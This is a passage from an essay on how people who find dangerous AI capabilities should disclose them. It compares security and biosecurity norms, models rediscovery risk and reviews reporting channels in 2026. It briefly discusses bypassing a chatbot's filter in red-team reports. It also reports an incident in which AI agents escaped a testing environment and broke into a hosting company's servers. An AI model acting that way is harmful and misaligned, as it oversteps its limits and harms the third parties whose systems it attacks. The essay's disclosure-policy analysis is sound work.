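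But the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because the companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody exploited. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't cause a wave of attacks, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Chinese companies also follow different disclosure rules, and the data can't show whether users installed the patches.

Software is also harder to repair than Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison suggests. They wrote that patches fully resolve a flaw and spread easily. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely, and another that found a patch for programs on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

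### A simple model of silence

A simple model illustrates how rediscovery and repair time combine. Suppose attackers find a flaw at a steady average rate of r times a year, and the flaw stays open for T years. The chance that they miss it during a short time Δt is about 1 − rΔt. Multiplying these chances over all T years gives e^(−rT), so the chance that attackers find the flaw before someone closes it is 1 − e^(−rT).

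The rates below are assumptions. A rate of 0.1 means one discovery every ten years on average. This rate is somewhat higher than the yearly figure in RAND's study of private attacks implies. A rate of 4 means one discovery every three months. Some flaws may now be even easier to find. Lbath and colleagues write that in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks. Someone tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

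| Danger | r | Time open | Chance that attackers find it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw that the finder tells nobody about | 0.1 | 10 years | 63% |
| The same flaw, reported privately and repaired | 0.1 | 90 days | 2.4% |
| Flaw that is easy to find with AI | 4 | 90 days | 63% |
| The same flaw, repaired faster | 4 | 30 days | 28% |
| Biological threat with no fix for 20 years | 0.01 | 20 years | 18% |

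At the lower rate, private reporting is far safer than silence, because the vendor can act. When r is 4, a 90-day embargo carries a 63% risk, the same as ten years of silence for the harder flaw. A 30-day embargo lowers the risk to 28%, but only if the vendor repairs the flaw within those 30 days. Kaufman recommends very short embargoes for this reason in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*. If the vendor still needs 90 days, publishing on day 30 gives the flaw to every attacker who hadn't found it.

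For the biological threat, 20 years of silence leaves an 18% chance that attackers discover the method, whereas publication reveals it to them at once. How long they have it before the fix also matters. If every finder stays silent, that time averages T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r years, counting cases in which they never discover it as zero. With r at 0.01 and T at 20, the average is about 1.9 years. With publication, attackers would have the method from the first day, so publication would lower the average only if it produced a defence within 1.9 years instead of 20.

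A higher rate reverses that conclusion. If r were 1 and the fix still took 20 years, attackers would have the method for an average of about 19 years before the fix, even if every finder stayed silent. Publication would then shorten that period if it brought the defence forward by more than a year. In both cases, telling only a few people who could build the defence just as fast would be better still, provided they kept the secret.

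Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) built a much more detailed model in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They argue that coordinated disclosure works when three conditions hold: attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before someone else finds it, and users install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an attack. AI threatens all three, so they ask whether the developer of a new AI model could restore the defenders' lead by giving defenders the model first.

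In their model, a defender has to find a flaw, write, test and release a patch, and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or study the patch. If both sides receive a better AI model on the same day, both work faster, but the attacker still has fewer steps. Withholding the AI model from everyone doesn't give defenders a lead either. In a case based on Mythos Preview, giving it to defenders first made attacks about a fifth less frequent than releasing it to everyone at once, and the best head start was 168 days.

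The 168-day figure is less certain than the general result. Five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated what each AI system could do. The model also includes only one AI laboratory, so no competitor can end the head start. In reality, Mythos Preview had an open-weight rival, GLM-5.3, in less than five months.

### What the simple model leaves out

The formula 1 − e^(−rT) leaves out the severity of a discovery. An 18% chance that someone learns to start a pandemic is far worse than a 63% chance that someone learns to break into an online shop. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that greater severity magnifies both the harm of a bad disclosure and the benefit of a good one, so it doesn't always favour silence.

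The formula also leaves out leaks. Suppose a finder tells 50 companies about a flaw with r at 0.1, and each company leaks such a secret at a rate of 0.02 a year. The combined rate is then 1.1, and the chance that attackers learn of the flaw within 90 days rises from 2.4% to about 24%. Telling more people is worthwhile only if they speed up the repair or protect enough users to justify this extra risk. Rants of a deranged squirrel argues that so many vendors depend on the Linux kernel that a fully coordinated release is impossible.

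A system also stays vulnerable after the vendor releases a patch, until someone installs it. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which Mythos Preview used public web browser patches to build working attacks within hours. If a company takes six months to install a patch, most of its exposure may come after the embargo ends.

So far, real-world attacks have not sped up to match. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay from publication to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Attackers may not yet be using the new tools widely, or the list may miss many of their attacks.

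Repair time also depends on how many other flaws people are finding. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repairs as a queue. When reports arrive faster than an organisation can deal with them, each flaw goes unrepaired for longer and attackers have more time to use it. Faster discovery can therefore make an organisation less safe.

The evidence for such a slowdown is mixed. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, publishes the dates of reports and fixes. Lbath and colleagues sampled its records and found that the median repair took 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. But that figure covers only flaws that vendors fixed. The share fixed was 5% to 26% in programmes that sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, compared with 58% to 94% in programmes that selected their reports more carefully. The programmes covered different software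 and periods, so the way they sent reports may explain only part of the gap.

Some defences work against many dangers at once, without anyone disclosing a particular one. Memory-safe programming languages prevent a common kind of mistake in how programs use memory. As Google adopted them for Android, the share of its security flaws caused by these mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Cleaner indoor air could similarly protect against many germs. Programmers needed to know that memory mistakes were dangerous, but not the details of every unpatched flaw. Public discussion of a general kind of danger can therefore be useful even when the details of a specific one should stay secret.

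Finally, the formula covers only discovery by attackers, so it leaves out the main reason for publishing the warning about mirror bacteria. Suppose well-meaning laboratories would create a dangerous organism at a rate of 0.05 a year if nobody warned them. The chance of at least one doing so within 20 years would be 63%, however well everyone else kept the secret. A warning that persuaded most of them to stop could prevent more harm than it caused, even if it also gave some attackers the idea.

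### One principle applied to different facts

Kaufman traced the two cultures to differences in what people can do about a known danger. On this view, both follow the same principle of sharing information when, and with whom, it will help defenders more than attackers. The model's results partly support this. A private report is best when the vendor is willing and the rate of rediscovery, r, is low. A shorter deadline is better when r rises and the vendor can work faster, and secrecy is better when r is low and no fix is in sight.

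*Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from CITP, a Princeton research centre, makes a similar point by comparing cryptographers with generals. Both keep secrets, but cryptographers prefer secrets they can replace, such as a numerical key. Generals would do the same if they could, but they can't encrypt a troopship, so they have to hide its route. Similarly, nobody can replace the human immune system the way a vendor can replace faulty code after its weakness becomes public.

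Both fields also tend to depart from their usual disclosure practices when a case is unusual. Computer security researchers kept Spectre and Meltdown secret for longer than normal, and people in biosecurity used coordinated disclosure for DNA-screening software. These exceptions would be harder to explain if the two cultures followed entirely different principles.

The claim is difficult to disprove in biology, though, because nobody has measured r, the rate at which attackers discover a threat. Over 20 years, a rate of 0.01 a year gives them an 18% chance of discovering it, while a rate of 0.2 gives them a 98% chance. Someone who favours silence can assume the lower rate and someone who favours openness the higher one, and both can say they are following the principle. The principle explains why biologists should usually be more careful than programmers with a danger that has no fix, but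 not how much more careful.

People also disagree when they have the same facts. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze showed how a person with one ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have been expensive and slow. Blaze published the method, and locksmiths called this irresponsible. Blaze and the locksmiths may have guessed differently about how many burglars already knew the trick, but Shevlane and Dafoe see a clash of professional cultures. The way people talk about a custom can hide the assumptions behind it. For example, people in computer security often say that disclosure lets users decide for themselves, but this is of little help to users who have no good options.

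Incentives can also lead people to depart from the principle. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article by Swire, which argues that whether disclosure helps security is largely a separate question from whether it helps an organisation compete. A company may hide a flaw that its customers need to know about, or share code openly because this attracts business. Scientists have a career incentive to publish because, as Lewis and colleagues observe, universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers withhold.

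Officials may have the opposite incentive. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) surveyed 186 people working in American homeland security. Two-thirds said the use of labels restricting unclassified information had increased since 2000, and only five said it had decreased. Shapiro and Siegel complain that policymakers usually ask whether information could help terrorists and neglect whether it could help everyone else. Secrecy can therefore grow without anyone comparing the harm of disclosure with its benefits.

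Trust in institutions also affects the decision to disclose. Shapiro and Siegel describe how government auditors' public reports of weak security at American nuclear power plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter rules. Publication was useful because the plants' owners had been slow to act without it. Schneier gives the same reason for full disclosure in software. By contrast, effective altruists new to biosecurity learn to rely on the judgement of senior colleagues.

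This trust also changes the numbers people put into the model. A finder who trusts a company to act on a private report will expect T to be a few weeks, while one who thinks the company will ignore the report will expect it to be years. The two can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same flaw even when they apply the same principle.

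## What someone who finds a dangerous AI capability can do

CERT/CC's handbook describes disclosing a software flaw as a loop. The finder asks what to do with the information and who else to tell, and keeps asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". This works well when a vendor can fix the flaw. Someone who finds a dangerous capability in an AI model may have no vendor to contact, and telling the wrong person may itself cause harm, so it helps to ask a few narrower questions.

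### What to ask before telling anyone

The finder should first work out what they have found. A dangerous answer from a chatbot may reveal a weak safeguard, a dangerous capability or both. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) notes that the two can be hard to separate, because people sometimes have to bypass a safeguard to reach the capability. The finder can check how often the result recurs and ask an expert whether it adds anything to published sources. Further testing to prove the danger can be illegal. Making a controlled drug to confirm that a model designed it correctly would be a crime, and prompting a model to work out nuclear secrets might be one too.

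The model's developer is the obvious one to act on the finding, but the companies that host the model's files, DNA manufacturers and government agencies may also be able to reduce the danger. These groups need different amounts of information. An engineer repairing a filter needs the steps that get past it, while a hosting company may need only the model's name and confirmation from an organization it trusts that the danger is real.

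The finder should then estimate who else is likely to make the same discovery, and how soon. As O'Brien and colleagues explain, defenders have time to prepare only while attackers either don't know about a capability or can't get a model that has it. Once anyone can download the model, that time lasts only until attackers learn of the capability.

Finally, the finder has to choose who else should help decide whether to publish. Consulting others reduces the unilateralist's curse, as long as they don't all get a veto. The group should include someone who understands the possible harm and someone who gains nothing from either publicity or secrecy.

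Three invented findings show how much the answers can differ.

### A weak filter on a hosted chatbot

Suppose a security researcher finds that a company's chatbot helps plan attacks on computer networks when the request is in an unusual form. The researcher tries this 20 times, gets help 14 times and stops. The company runs the model on its own servers and can repair its filter.

The researcher's report should give the method, its success rate, the model version and how the researcher accessed it, such as through the company's website or another firm's product. Developers need these details to find the fault, but Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. The report can leave out the parts of the chatbot's answers that would be most useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

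Many people test chatbots, so someone else may soon find the same weakness. The researcher could therefore give the company 30 days and then publish a general description, whether or not the company has acted. The researcher should publish the method only after confirming that the company has fixed the filter and that other companies' models don't have the same weakness. If other models do have it, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help approach those companies. The researcher should also read the terms of any bounty before submitting the report, because a broad confidentiality agreement could rule out publication.

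### A biological ability in a model anyone can download

Suppose instead that a university biologist tests an open-weight model, which thousands of people have already copied, and finds that it gives correct, practical help with a step in pathogen research that beginners usually get wrong.

The developer can't recall those copies, but telling it is still worthwhile because it can withhold the next version, which will probably be more capable. Hosting sites can remove the files, which would at least make casual downloads harder. DNA companies can check certain orders more closely if someone tells them what to look for. None of them needs the model's full answers, though a government laboratory might need those answers to confirm the finding.

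If a public warning named the model, attackers would know which file to download and could use it the same day. The biologist can't rely on the long delay that made the mirror bacteria warning safer to publish, and should keep the model's name and the details private at first.

O'Brien and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which outside researchers discover that an AI tool can design viable pathogens. A defence laboratory confirms the result, the developer restricts access to the tool, and agencies work with DNA companies to improve screening. But the researchers in this scenario find the problem before release, when the developer can still restrict the tool. Testing an open-weight model is far more useful before its developer publishes the parameters than afterwards.

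The biologist and the people consulted could agree to reconsider every six months whether to keep the finding secret, instead of setting a publication deadline. If several downloadable models had gained the same ability by the time of a review, hiding the name of one would protect very little, and a general public statement might help governments justify spending on defences.

### A training method that improves every model

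Suppose an engineer discovers a change to the training process that produces an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. There is no flaw for a vendor to fix. A company could use the method to match today's leading models for far less money, or to build a much more capable model on the same budget.

An AI company that hears about this method has a reason to use it, unlike a software company that hears about a flaw, which has a reason to remove it. Publication would give the method to every company at once, including those that do little safety testing, and leave everyone less time to prepare for the models that followed.

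There are also good arguments for publishing. If one company kept the method to itself, it could gain a large lead over its rivals and over the governments trying to supervise it. Academic safety researchers, who can't afford to train large models, could use the method to study more capable ones. Other companies may soon find the method anyway.

Keeping a training method secret can slow its spread even after one rival has rediscovered it, provided that nobody leaks it. Suppose ten other companies are independently looking for such improvements, and each would find this one after two years on average. The first would find it after about ten weeks on average, but any particular company would still have a 61% chance of lacking it after a year. One hostile finder is enough for an attack using a software flaw, whereas a training method speeds up the whole field only when many companies have it.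 Engineers often change employers, though, so the method might not stay secret for long.

Regulators need to know that the method exists, but not how it works. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2024 that governments were using computing power to decide which AI models to regulate. A dangerous model trained with a tenth of the usual computing power could escape such rules. They also suggested that developers might report the projected capabilities of models they plan to train. The engineer's company could tell a government institute how much computing power the method saves and what the next model will probably be able to do, without revealing how the method works.

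Companies can also share safety measures without sharing the method. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. One example it gives for AI is sharing carefully defined risk thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to require action.

An engineer at an AI company probably can't stop the company from using the method, but can press for more safety testing first. An academic has more freedom to stay silent but also more to gain from publishing, and so should consult someone with no stake in the paper. Keeping the method private is the better default, because the finder can reverse that decision later. But the case for secrecy is weaker here than for the biological ability, because nobody knows whether slowing progress across the field would be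 worth the extra power that secrecy would give to whoever already had the method.

### Where a finder can report in late 2026

The developer can act most directly, but finding the right person to tell may be hard. Longpre and colleagues report that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing ways to report flaws, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight of the 12 reporting systems they compared coordinate with other organisations. With the other four, a finder may have to contact everyone else separately or use a tool such as FLARE-AI.

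Government institutes have no product to protect when they judge a finding. The UK AI Security Institute has the staff to test the leading models and has published many of its results. Its American counterpart, CAISI (recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), is in a weaker position. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

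Two former officials also said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). For now, a finder who reports to CAISSI can't be sure who will read the report or whether the public will learn the result.

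A June 2026 executive order created another federal process, but only for cyber capabilities. Government agencies use a classified test to identify the most capable models, and participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before first releasing it to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. These arrangements help developers and agencies communicate but offer little to an outsider with a biological finding.

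The Frontier Model Forum lets its member companies warn each other about shared dangers. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found that companies held back from sharing this information because they feared leaking trade secrets or breaking competition law. The members later agreed to share information, but this doesn't guarantee that a warning reaches companies outside the Forum, such as the developer of an open-weight model.

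Some companies now let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* describes giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with METR and three other organisations that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. If company rules allow it, an employee who finds something dangerous can therefore talk to someone who understands the company's systems but doesn't work for it.

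In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Employees planning to speak to an outside evaluator should get written confirmation of what they may share.

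### Legal duties and protections

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover the most advanced AI models and include incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A capability that nobody has yet misused may not count as an incident. SB 53 didn't cover even a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

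California may extend its rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations on wider incident reporting and on auditors working inside AI companies (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On November 18, the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

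Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, so they offer little help to someone who reports a dangerous but legal AI capability. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

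SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Congress was still considering federal protections in August 2026. An employee should therefore get legal advice before reporting outside the company. Independent researchers have no job at the company to lose, but they may need a safe harbour.

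### A single place to send reports

In 2024, after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a more orderly system. They adapted coordinated disclosure to "dual-use" capabilities, which people can use for either harm or defence. Anyone who found such a capability, whether a developer, an outside tester or a member of the public, would report it to a single government office. The office would check how urgent the report was and pass it to defenders able to respond, such as agencies, AI companies or DNA manufacturers. A lead agency would organise the response to each kind of danger.

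They expected the office to need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten leading companies. They also wanted a common scale for deciding whether a report called for monitoring, closer attention or immediate action.

In one of their examples, a company discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the government office, and federal agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them patched. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview was broadly similar, but Anthropic chose its own partners and had a much shorter head start.

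Parts of the proposed system now exist, but nobody has joined them together.

| Proposed in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One government office to receive reports | No office has this general role |
| A legal duty to report dangerous capabilities | Three states require reports of certain incidents, and federal testing is voluntary |
| Government staff able to test models | CAISSI is small, and other agencies assess cyber capabilities |
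| A common way to describe and rank reports | FLARE-AI offers a common form, but companies still judge severity themselves |
| Clear reporting channels at AI companies | Some companies have them, but many don't accept reports about AI misuse |
| Legal protection for people who report | California protects some employees, and Congress was still considering federal protections in August |

When the proposal appeared, an executive order required developers to give the government certain test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

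A single office would save finders from guessing whom to contact, but spies would want the secrets it held. O'Brien and colleagues therefore insisted that the office have very strong security and that no company or other interested party be able to control it. The doubts about CAISSI's independence show that the second condition may be hard to meet. The proposal also deals mainly with how quickly developers should tell the government, and much less with when the public should find out. Without a set date for reviewing the secrecy, a report could stay secret long after the reason for it had gone.

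### Who is suited to this work?

People trained in computer security know how to report a flaw so that a stranger can reproduce it. They also learn to test a company's fix themselves instead of trusting its assurance that the problem is solved. Both habits would help with the chatbot's weak filter. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less aware of coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts were, though this finding comes from conversations, not a systematic survey.

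The same habits could do harm with the downloadable model. In computer security, a working demonstration settles arguments about whether a flaw is real, but a full demonstration of the biological ability would contain the dangerous information. When the developer says that it can't recall the copies, someone used to evasive vendors may take this for an excuse and publish to increase the pressure, even though pressure can't bring the copies back. Testing further out of curiosity is also riskier here, because each test may produce more material that could leak.

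Biosecurity training encourages people to stop before they collect dangerous details and to ask who needs them. It also teaches them to consider readers who might misuse a report, which a programmer writing for other programmers can easily forget. But a person with this training might describe the weak filter too vaguely for engineers to find it, or wait indefinitely for the company to reply. Someone who has learned to defer to senior colleagues may also accept the company's judgement too readily.

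Neither background prepares someone much for handling the training method. A security researcher would have no vendor to report it to. A biologist might see the value of keeping quiet, but would have no special knowledge of how a secret advantage affects competition between AI companies.

The available career advice, including Kaufman's essay and Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance, is mostly for people entering biosecurity, and very little of it covers a move into AI. One piece of advice on biosecurity policy is that junior and non-technical people should be especially careful about what they say and write. The career advice draws on the experience of people in the field, but it isn't evidence that following it leads to better decisions.

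There is little evidence on personal fit, because no study cited here tests whether people from one field handle dangerous AI capabilities better than people from the other. In a simple experiment, researchers could give both groups the same invented findings and compare whom they would tell and what they would publish. Until someone does this, judgements about fit rest on each field's customs, which individuals may not follow.

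Security specialists probably suit work on safeguards, which involves pressing for repairs, and biologists suit tests of biological capabilities, which involve recognising a correct answer without spreading it. Temperament is likely to matter too. Someone who needs public credit may be unhappy in a job where the best work stays unpublished, and someone who finds it hard to contradict an employer may struggle to say that a fix has failed. People who are unsure can try the work before changing careers by reporting an ordinary software flaw through a coordinator or joining a biosecurity reading group.
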